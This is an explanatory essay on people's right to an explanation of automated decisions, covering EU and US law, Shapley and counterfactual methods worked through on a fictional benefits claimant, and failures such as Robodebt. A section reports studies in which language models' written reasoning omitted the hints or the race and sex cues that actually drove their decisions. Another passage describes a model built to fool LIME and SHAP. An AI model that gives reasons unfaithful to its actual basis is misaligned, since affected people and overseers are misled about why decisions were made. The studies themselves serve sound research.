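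"Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the ..." argues that the GDPR requires only an explanation of how a system works in general. The safeguards listed in Article 22(3) don't include an explanation. The Parliament wanted one in the article itself, but it ended up only in recital 71, and recitals aren't binding. Article 15 repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which apply before any decision is made, so the paper interprets it the same way.

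Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in an article of the same year. They saw no reason to limit the answer to what a company could have said before the decision, because a person can make a request under Article 15 afterwards. They thought "meaningful" had to mean meaningful to the person who asked, and that the information must at least enable her to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation can be separated as neatly as Wachter and colleagues supposed, because anyone with the complete model and the inputs can work out the result.

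That last argument holds for the postcard. Given the formula and the wages on file, Marta can add up the 80 points herself and see where they came from. With a learned formula, she could run the program and get 80 again without understanding why, so the distinction still matters in practice. The court eventually decided the legal question in line with Selbst and Powles's view.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

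The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

Austria's data protection regulator ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind its automated assessment of CK's credit. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". Oddly, this information showed that she had very good credit.

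In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the law, and the ruling became final. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, considered that Dun & Bradstreet had already said enough, although it had told CK nothing new since the ruling. She challenged that too. The Vienna court that heard her case appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert listed:

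- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to get a list of scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was accurate. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires.

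The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right. CK may contest an automated decision, and she can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for it. The judges described a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result. They used recital 71 to interpret a binding article, which avoided the objection that the recital itself is not binding.

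The words "actually applied" matter because CK's file contained a discrepancy. Dun & Bradstreet had described a calculation in which she did well, but the operator had turned her down. If a different profile led to the refusal, the company must explain how it arrived at that profile and why the results differ, not just describe the favourable calculation.

Sending the affected person a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculation is no excuse for not explaining it. The CJEU ruled only that sending a formula is not an explanation. It didn't say that a formula is always useless or always secret.

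For profiling like this, the CJEU said that the Vienna court might find it sufficient to explain how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary from the following week, presents this as something every explanation must contain, but the CJEU offered it as one possible approach.

It can work very well. The office could tell Marta that with the wages she declared, she would have scored 30 and kept her supplement. It could also tell her that if she hadn't moved, she would have scored 60 and still lost it. Both statements are true, but only the first helps her. The judgment doesn't settle which changes an organisation has to describe, so an organisation that would rather not be challenged could choose the least useful one.

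Marta would also need to see the wage records themselves. The CJEU treats this as a separate right, which comes from the opening words of Article 15(1) and lets people check that the data about them is correct. In a case like hers, a person can use the explanation to find the relevant record, then see the error in the copy of the data.

The CJEU ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see. An Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* calls this a first step, because consumers still can't demand the protected information directly.

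The French approach is simpler for the affected person, since an authority that can't disclose how its algorithm works may not use it to make decisions without a human. The same rule would be harsh on private companies, because competitors could apply for a loan just to learn the formula. But weighing each case takes time, and few people would persist as long as CK did over a €10 phone contract. CK won in 2019, the CJEU ruled more than five years later, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

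### What national authorities have made of it

Austria's regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the country's association of financial service providers within two weeks, saying it expected a high standard from then on. A general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and the answer had to address the individual's own case. The regulator also reminded companies that it could fine them.

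German regulators have already fined companies over automated credit card refusals. In May 2023, Berlin's commissioner fined a bank €300,000 over one such refusal, as IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making* reports. A similar case in Hamburg ended in September 2025 with a fine of €492,000. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a statement by the city's data protection commissioner, a financial company had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit and didn't give them adequate information when they asked why. The company accepted the fine, which the commissioner had reduced considerably because it cooperated and worked hard to improve its answers.

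In November 2025, the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled in favour of OQ, the applicant whose complaint led to the SCHUFA judgment of 2023. According to a summary by IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, Hesse's data protection commissioner had refused to act against SCHUFA because he thought it had answered her questions sufficiently. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA had failed to explain which factors, with which weights, had produced her score of 85.96%. The commissioner now has to make SCHUFA explain this.

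Two other German courts, both regional courts in Bavaria, disagreed in April 2025 about whether credit agencies must explain their scores. LG Bayreuth (2025) held that an agency must explain which data affected a score, in what way and with what weight, and that trade secrecy was no defence. It also accepted that people can claim compensation for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque processing causes. LG München II (2025) had dismissed a similar claim earlier that month, finding no automated decision under Article 22 and therefore no duty to explain the logic. It also allowed the agency to keep its algorithm secret.

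The Munich court's view of secrecy is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's judgment if it means that a company may withhold everything without anyone weighing the interests. Its other ground is more troublesome because it follows from the text of Article 15(1)(h), which guarantees information about the logic "at least" for automated decisions under Article 22. The words "at least" leave room to argue for more, but *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned only automated decisions. If software suspends Marta's supplement by itself, she can demand an explanation, even though the office relies on a statute rather than a contract or consent. But if a caseworker really considers her file and then follows the score, Marta may have no such right under the GDPR.

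People also have to know that they are being scored before they can ask for an explanation. datenschutz notizen reports that the privacy group noyb helped 2,440 people request their data from the credit agency CRIF, and found that CRIF had passed on more than 28,000 scores. According to noyb, people often don't know that anyone is using their data to score them, and the explanations they get are often cursory.

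### Article 86 and decisions that a person takes

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap. It applies to a decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, and doesn't require the decision to be based "solely" on that output. Marta therefore has the right to an explanation if the score was a basis for the decision, even if a caseworker spent half an hour on her file.

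The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and she must consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She doesn't have to prove the harm to get an explanation. The deployer must then explain to her, clearly and meaningfully, what part the system played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were.

Neither of these quite explains the score. The office might write to Marta that a risk score had selected her file for review, and that a caseworker had suspended the payment because employers reported twice the wages she declared. That would probably satisfy the article, and it is what she needs. But the office might instead write that the score was one of several factors in an overall assessment, and it is not yet clear whether that would count as "meaningful". The European consumer organisation BEUC argues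 in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the GDPR's concept of an explanation also applies under the AI Act, and asks the EU for guidelines that would give people explanations they can act on.

The duty falls on the deployer, which may not know much about a system it bought. The duty covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, but not critical infrastructure. It doesn't cover systems that are exempt from the high-risk category, for instance because they only do preparatory work. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Marta would therefore rely on the GDPR for a decision made by software alone.

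It is hard to say whether Article 86 already applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its start date, when most of the Act began to apply. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment did not change it. On a literal reading, people have had this right since August 2026.

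However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out. A company could argue that no system in Annex III is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. But the legislators justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and an office doesn't need a technical standard to tell Marta why it stopped her money. The company's argument fits the structure of the Act better, but the opposing argument better fits its purpose, and the question remains open.

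Marta may have to wait beyond December 2027 for a right to an explanation. If the extra time for systems that public authorities already use also covers Article 86, the Act might not require her office to give her one until August 2030.

### American credit refusals

Lenders in the United States have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, whether a loan officer or a computer decided. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer must give the specific principal reasons or say how to ask for them. The lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach the required score.

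According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving an applicant more than four reasons for a credit denial is unlikely to help. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. It must name the true factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

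If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose any score it relied on and the main factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers these rules, issued guidance stating that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. Agencies can withdraw guidance, but the duty to give such reasons is in the statute and the regulation. The changes to Regulation B that the Bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination, not these notices.

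American applicants thus get a less detailed explanation than CK was entitled to, but they don't need to hire a lawyer to get it. Such a notice to Marta might list "reported income, length of residence, length of employment". The first item would puzzle her, and she would then see the duplicated wages in the free copy of her file. The notice and the file together may be more useful for finding a mistake in the data than a long explanation that arrives after five years of litigation.

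### Is an explanation of the score a legal reason?

A private lender may refuse a loan for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so a true explanation is often all it can give the applicant. A benefits office also needs a legal ground for its decision. The statute in Marta's case allows an officer to suspend a payment if it appears that the claimant was overpaid. Of her 80 points, 20 come from having moved house. That partly explains why the software picked her file, but moving house is not the same as being overpaid, so a letter stopping her payment could not give it as the reason.

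It seems more defensible to treat a high score as a good reason to open Marta's file, and then to require the office to find evidence of overpayment in it, than to suspend her on the score alone. The office could reply that the score is evidence. If 90% of claimants who score 80 turn out to have been overpaid, then it does "appear" that Marta was, and courts regularly act on probabilities. This argument has some force, especially when the law requires only an appearance of overpayment. But it also justifies suspending everyone with that score, including the one in ten who weren't overpaid, and gives them nothing specific to answer. They resemble the other claimants, so they can't rebut the score by pointing to a difference.

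A legal reason can also conceal the real one. A caseworker might confirm the suspension without reading the file, then enter "undeclared wages" as the reason. The decision would look adequately justified to a court that saw only the letter. English courts are wary of reasons that an authority produces only after a challenge, but they can't easily spot reasons that a caseworker added just after confirming the decision. An explanation of how the score was calculated and a log of how long the file was open would help a court see whether the stated reason had anything to do with the decision.

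Marta therefore needs the legal reason and the explanation together. A good letter would name the power to suspend, state that two employers had each reported the same amount for April, enclose both records, mention that a risk score had selected her file, and tell her how to object. It wouldn't be long. To write it, a caseworker would have to compare the two records, and might then phone one of the employers instead of sending the letter.

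## How is one decision explained, and is the explanation true?

A caseworker who compares two wage records can write Marta a good letter without a special method. A score with many inputs is harder to explain, because somebody first has to work out what made it high. Several methods do this for a single result, and a formula short enough to calculate by hand is a good way to check them.

Suppose the office now scores Marta on three inputs: how many monthly reports she filed late (*L*), how many times she changed address in the past year (*A*), and how many months her income was irregular (*M*).

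Score = 15*L* + 10*A* + 5*M*, plus 10 if *L* ≥ 1 and *A* ≥ 2

The software recommends suspension at 60 points or more. Marta's record shows two late reports, two address changes and three irregular months, so she scores 30 + 20 + 15 + 10 = 75.

Marta filed both reports on time, but a fault in the office's website recorded them days later, so they were wrongly counted as late. With the correct dates, she would score 35. Neither she nor her caseworker knows this yet.

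### Dividing up the points

Feature attribution divides one output into the contributions of each input. It needs a reference claimant to compare Marta with, so the office picks one with no late reports, one address change and two irregular months, who scores 20. The method then divides the 55-point gap between the two scores among the inputs.

Most of the points are easy to attribute. Marta's late reports add 30, her extra move adds 10 and her extra irregular month adds 5. The other 10 are the bonus, which she gets only because she has both late reports and two moves. If the office starts with the reference claimant and swaps in Marta's values one at a time, the bonus appears when it changes the second of those two inputs, whichever that is.

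| Order of swapping | Late reports | Address changes | Irregular months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late reports before address changes | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Address changes before late reports | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Average over all six orders | 35 | 15 | 5 |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, proposed them in 1953 as a way to share out what a group of players achieves together. For an input *i* out of *n* inputs, the formula is

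*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the score of an imaginary claimant who has Marta's values for the inputs in *S* and the reference claimant's values for the rest. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before input *i*, and the second is the number of points that input *i* then adds. For late reports, the four possible sets give 30/3 + 40/6 + 30/6 + 40/3 = 35.

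Lundberg and Lee built the popular method SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They proved that, within a broad class of methods that add up contributions, only Shapley values have three sensible properties: the contributions add up to the result, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes that input matter more.

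The proof establishes one correct answer only for a given *v*. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that researchers define an "absent" input in many ways and get very different results. The version above, which they call Baseline Shapley, uses a single reference person. Another common version averages over people in the data who share some of the person's values, and it can give credit to inputs the model never uses. They trained a model to predict how diabetes would progress. The model ignored seven of the ten available inputs, but this version gave all seven a share of the credit. An office that had removed sex from its formula could therefore send out explanations that still listed sex.

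### The smallest change that would have helped

A counterfactual explanation doesn't need a reference claimant. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to differ for them to get another result, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or do better next time, without having to learn how the model works. To find one, they search for a changed record *x*′ that solves

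min over *x*′, max over *λ*: *λ* (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the person's real record, *f* is the model, *y*′ is the result the person wanted, and *d* measures how far the changed record is from the real one. For Marta, let *f* be 1 if the software recommends suspension and 0 if it doesn't, and let *y*′ be 0. The weight *λ* grows until any record that still leads to suspension is penalized too heavily to be chosen, which leaves the closest record that keeps her supplement.

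With three inputs, the office can try the possible changes. If Marta had one fewer address change, she would lose 10 points and the bonus, which would bring her score to 55 and reverse the recommendation. One fewer late report would bring her score only to 60, so the software would still recommend suspension. If changing any input by one counts as one step, removing one address change is the smallest change that reverses the recommendation.

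The two methods therefore point to different inputs. Attribution assigns most of Marta's points to late reports, but the counterfactual changes only her moves. Neither result is wrong, because attribution measures how far each input moved her score from the reference claimant's, while the counterfactual is the smallest change that would bring her score below 60.

Neither method can detect the mistake about the website, because both treat the record as true. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people check their data for errors, but this one leads Marta to check her addresses, which are correct. They also warned that a single counterfactual may rest on data that is correct and unchangeable even though the person could have corrected something else, so they recommended giving several.

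The methods also don't show that the ground for a decision is lawful. Even if Marta's list of points is accurate, moving house is not a legal ground for stopping her money. But the methods can expose an unlawful ground. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, a model made of many simple connected calculations, to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They then worked out what would have had to be different about each student for the model to predict an average grade. For Black students, the changes included being white, so the model's predictions depended on race. If race had not appeared in these counterfactuals, the predictions could still have depended on it, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts that affect a result.

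### One score, several explanations

The office can change the explanation of Marta's score without changing her record or the formula, by choosing a different reference claimant. If the reference claimant had also moved twice, the reference score would be 30. Marta's late reports would then account for 40 of the remaining 45 points, her irregular months for 5 and her moves for none. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point with a smaller example, a model that multiplies two inputs. Each explanation is correct for its own reference point, because each makes a different comparison.

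The result also depends on which output the office explains. Kumar and Chandran (*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, 2021) found that Shapley values for a probability and for the yes-or-no decision based on it can differ on which input matters most, and even on the direction of its effect. When Marta is compared with the original reference claimant, the system recommends suspension only if both her late reports and her second move are counted, whatever her income. If the office divides credit for the recommendation instead of the score, late reports and moves get half each and irregular income gets none. A letter that called late reports "the main reason" would be accurate about the score but not about the recommendation.

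Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One method, LIME, fits a simple formula to a model's results for slightly altered versions of one person's record. On data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods tended to disagree at least as much on a neural network as on a simpler model. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey about how to settle such disagreements, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they had no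 answer.

Even a single method can give different explanations for the same decision. Calculating Shapley values exactly takes 8 combinations for three inputs but over a billion for 30, so they are often estimated. SHAP also usually compares a person with a sample of other people instead of one reference claimant. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the person the same but drew a new sample of 100 people for each run. In their example, the first run attributed a refused loan mainly to the amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan, while the second attributed it to savings, the checking account and credit history.

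How often two runs disagreed about the most important input varied widely. With one type of neural network and a large set of credit records, they disagreed in 42.9% of comparisons, which a better sampling method reduced to 32.0%. On two small datasets, the leading input stayed first in about 96% of runs. Explanations were sometimes unstable even when the prediction was confident.

An office could make its explanations look stable by always using the same 100 people, but that would only hide the problem. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the method several times and reporting how much the results vary. This would be honest, but a claimant can't do much with a letter stating that late reports were the main reason in three runs out of five.

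A decision can also have several counterfactuals. Marta would have kept her supplement with no late reports, which gives 35, or with one fewer late report and one fewer irregular month, which gives 55. Which change is smallest depends on *d*. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people. If late reports typically vary by three and address changes by one, removing both late reports has a distance of two thirds, making it the smallest change. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar search methods produce significantly different counterfactuals.

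People may also read more into a counterfactual than it contains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who assumes the advice will still hold when she is two years older. It may not hold if the model is complex, and it can fail even with Marta's formula. Suppose Marta waits until one of her moves is more than a year old, as the counterfactual suggests, but has one more month of irregular income in the meantime. She then scores 60, and the software recommends suspension again.

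### When the office chooses the explanation

These ambiguities matter less when everyone wants the same thing. Engineers debugging a model can try six methods and learn from the differences. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish such cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In an adversarial setting, for example, a bank has to explain a refusal to a customer who may use the explanation against it. The bank then has a reason to pick, from the many explanations available, the one that is hardest to challenge.

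In Marta's case, the explanation that is hardest to challenge is the address change, which gives her no reason to look at the late reports. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines a cherry-picked counterfactual as one that does not rank first under the provider's own stated ranking. By that definition, an office can't cherry-pick if it has never stated a ranking, and it can also comply by following a ranking it chose to discourage appeals. A rule that fixed the ranking in advance would help. For someone like Marta, it should rank facts the office might have recorded wrongly above facts nobody disputes.

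A dishonest provider can go further and design a model so that the method gives a false explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) did this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Both methods use the model to score people who don't exist, such as a claimant with Marta's late reports and someone else's address history. The researchers trained their model to recognise these artificial people. It discriminated by race against real defendants but used a harmless input to score the artificial ones, and the explanations often named that input.

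That takes deliberate fraud, which is probably rare in a benefits office. Choosing a convenient reference point takes only a software setting, and the person who chooses it may not notice that it favours the office. Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner with enough access to test the explanations properly could test the decisions directly, which would be more useful. They conclude that where society isn't willing to leave the deployer any discretion, it should forbid black-box models, whose workings people can't follow, and use models that people can interpret.

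### Rudin's case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had already argued this in 2019. According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), Rudin considers explanations of black boxes fundamentally inadequate for high-stakes decisions and wants interpretable models from the start. One of Rudin's arguments is that an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanation matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and nobody knows which cases those are.

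The argument works well against methods that approximate a model with a simpler one, as LIME does, but less well against counterfactuals, because the claim that one move fewer would have given Marta 55 points is exactly true of the formula. But the office selected this claim, which is a better reason to agree with Rudin. If Marta had the formula and her record, she could see the two late reports, set them to zero and get 35. Nobody would have to choose a reference claimant or a distance for her. Lundberg and Lee, whose SHAP is a standard tool for explaining black boxes, likewise write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

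Rudin also argued that complicated scores make clerical errors harder to find. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with an excellent record of rehabilitation, was refused parole after an error in one of the many answers behind his COMPAS score. He could see his answers but not how much each one counted.

In tests on tables of meaningful facts, such as income and past convictions, simple models are often almost as accurate as complex ones, which weakens the usual objection that they make more mistakes. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS with a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time and the formula about 67%. Rudin and colleagues got similar accuracy from three easily memorised rules about age, sex and previous offences. Kruschel and colleagues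 (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, used 20 datasets to compare standard machine learning with models whose separate effects people can plot and read. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

A readable model can also prevent harm that an accuracy test would miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent such patients straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some patients with asthma. Because the model was readable, the researchers could see the rule and remove it.

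Simple formulas don't match complex models on every task. Reoffending is hard to predict with any model, so a complex one could do little better than a simple formula. But complex models are far more accurate on images and on free text such as Marta's letter, which no short formula can read. In a large office, even a small loss of accuracy means many extra mistakes, and a simpler formula alone doesn't justify them.

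Another reply is that people do not always understand a readable model. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested this in two areas of public policy. They asked people to predict a model's output and name its most important input, and found that black boxes with explanations could be as understandable as interpretable models. This finding weakens Rudin's case if the aim is to understand the system in general. It matters less for someone with one disputed record, who needs to do a single calculation correctly.

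Rudin seems to be right about Marta's score. The inputs are few and meaningful, and the office would have to measure the gain from a more complex model before it could justify making the score harder to understand. Publishing the formula might help some people avoid detection, for example by not reporting a move. But if people avoid being flagged by filing their reports on time, the formula has served its purpose.

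### When a language model writes the reasons

Offices increasingly use language models to draft letters, summarise files or propose decisions. A language model can give a reason in plain English for any decision without these calculations, but it could write an equally fluent reason for the opposite decision.

In the simplest arrangement, other software calculates the score and the language model only writes the letter. The model has no information about how the score was calculated unless the office supplies it. Given only "score 75, suspend", it may write that Marta failed to declare income, because that is the usual reason in such letters. The office can largely prevent this by supplying the calculation and the records, and by checking each statement in the draft against them.

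If the language model also proposes the decision, researchers call its written reasons faithful when they are the ones that produced the result. To test this, they can ask a model the same question twice, once with a hint added, such as a note that a professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

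*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now well out of date, so the figures don't describe current ones. But they show that a model can write pages of sensible reasoning that leave out what determined its answer.

Omissions like this also occur in decisions about people. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen job applicants and changed only the names and other signs of race and sex. Once the instructions included realistic details about the employer, the models favoured Black and female applicants, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates, but their written reasoning gave no sign of this.

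In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such influences in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Their program proposes a characteristic, alters it in many applications, and flags it if the decisions change but the characteristic doesn't appear in the reasoning. Besides race and sex, it found influences that nobody had thought to test, such as how formally an applicant wrote. In a benefits office, claimants who write poorly could get a worse result and be given reasons that refer only to their income.

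More encouragingly, the research organisation METR reported in August 2025 that when a hint was too complicated for a model to use without working through it in writing, the model's written reasoning nearly always showed it using the hint. Written reasoning may therefore be fairly informative about decisions that need many steps. It may not reveal the influence of a name or a spelling mistake, because these can affect a decision without the model having to work anything out.

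The office can run the same kind of test itself by changing the name in Marta's file or correcting her spelling, having the model decide many times, and comparing the results. This is also a counterfactual method, and it relies on what the model does rather than what it writes about itself. It works best across many files, because a language model may give different answers to the same file by chance. It can't show whether the explanation in a single letter is true. It is therefore safer to settle the findings first, with a record for each, and use the model only to word the letter.

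### Can people use what they are told?

A faithful explanation still fails if the person who receives it can't use it. Much of the research on usefulness has tested professionals, with poor results. For instance, in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) found that none of eight versions of Shapley values made fraud reviewers more accurate, though several made them more confident. The people affected by a decision have less training, and, as Mike stresses, EU law requires an explanation to enable them to contest the decision.

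Explanations can help people predict a system's decisions. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, showed 127 volunteers the decisions of a simple system and asked them to predict new ones. Those given counterfactuals predicted better than those given no explanation, but no better than those given ordinary statements of cause. But they were more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. Claimants' satisfaction with a decision letter would therefore be poor evidence that it helps them understand the decision.

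People also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik and colleagues showed people without technical training explanations that divided a result among its inputs, much like Marta's 35, 15 and 5. Participants rated their understanding lower after they had to apply it.

Interactive explanations seem to work better. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng and colleagues, 2019), people understood a university admissions algorithm better when they could change an applicant's details and see the result than when they were shown the algorithm's inner workings, though it took them longer. Their trust in the algorithm didn't change, which is arguably good, since understanding a system is no reason to approve of it.

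Few studies test whether people can win a justified appeal. Most measure whether the process seems fair. In an experiment by Yurrita and colleagues (2023) with 267 people and an imaginary loan, explanations made participants feel better informed, and a chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer, but nobody had to find an error. A more useful test would give people the office's letter and a file with one false entry, then count how many object to that entry and attach the right document. An office could run this test in an afternoon with two versions of Marta's letter, one that mentions her moves and one that lists the dates of her late reports.

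*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) suggests letting affected people question the model repeatedly, so that they, rather than the provider, choose which changes to try. Repeated questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data, so the office might have to limit the questions. The paper also acknowledges that people need some idea of what evidence to look for. With such a tool, Marta could set her late reports to zero and see her score fall to 35, but she would be unlikely to think of this unless the office had told her it had two late reports on record.

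## What happened when governments automated decisions about benefits, debts and immigration?

Marta is invented, but governments have sent letters like hers to hundreds of thousands of real people. The five systems described here became known because somebody sued, complained or forced officials to release documents, so they show how automated decisions go wrong but not how often this happens.

### Robodebt

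From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only totals that employers had reported for longer periods, often a year. The software divided each total evenly into fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

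Suppose Marta earns A$2,000 a fortnight at her warehouse for half the year and gets no shifts for the other half. She claims benefits only when she has no work, and truthfully declares that she earned nothing. The tax office records her income for the year as A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would calculate that she had failed to declare A$1,000 for every fortnight she claimed.

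Legally, the department decided that a debt existed, but if a person didn't respond or left gaps in the online form, the software filled in missing information with averages and calculated the debt. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes a later inquiry's finding that debts based on incorrect data were "issued with no review". The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), reported in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* that the department used to find about 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigate the 20,000 riskiest, but expected to pursue 783,000 in 2016–17. It could pursue so many partly because it stopped using its legal power to get pay records from employers, which left people to find payslips that were sometimes years old.

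The first letters left out the phone number of the team that handled these cases, and many people who complained to the Ombudsman hadn't realised that the department would average their income. In evidence published by the Parliament of Australia, a witness told a Senate committee that the earliest version asked people to go online and "confirm" their tax information. The annual total was usually right, so some people confirmed it, and the software then averaged it.

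The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Justice Murphy (2021) gave these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, which approved the first settlement of a class action. Justice Beach (2026) referred in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* to many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt claim.

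In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging income might not comply with the legislation, which required actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. A tribunal that heard individual appeals then repeatedly rejected the method, but the department kept using it for everyone else. The scheme ended only after people took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The following year, the government reduced the debts to zero and the prime minister apologised, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

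In 2021 Murphy declared that a debt was invalid if the department had relied only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned a steady income. Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known it was unlawful. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, then uncovered thousands of documents. Claimants used them to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Beach set aside the 2021 settlement, which had been worth about A$112 million, and approved another of up to A$548.5 million on top of it. Because the parties settled, the court did not try the allegation. Some claimants will wait until July 2028 for their money.

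### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. The software decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. It searched claims going back to 2007 for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. In a later federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that it also spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks in that quarter, much the same mistake as in Robodebt.

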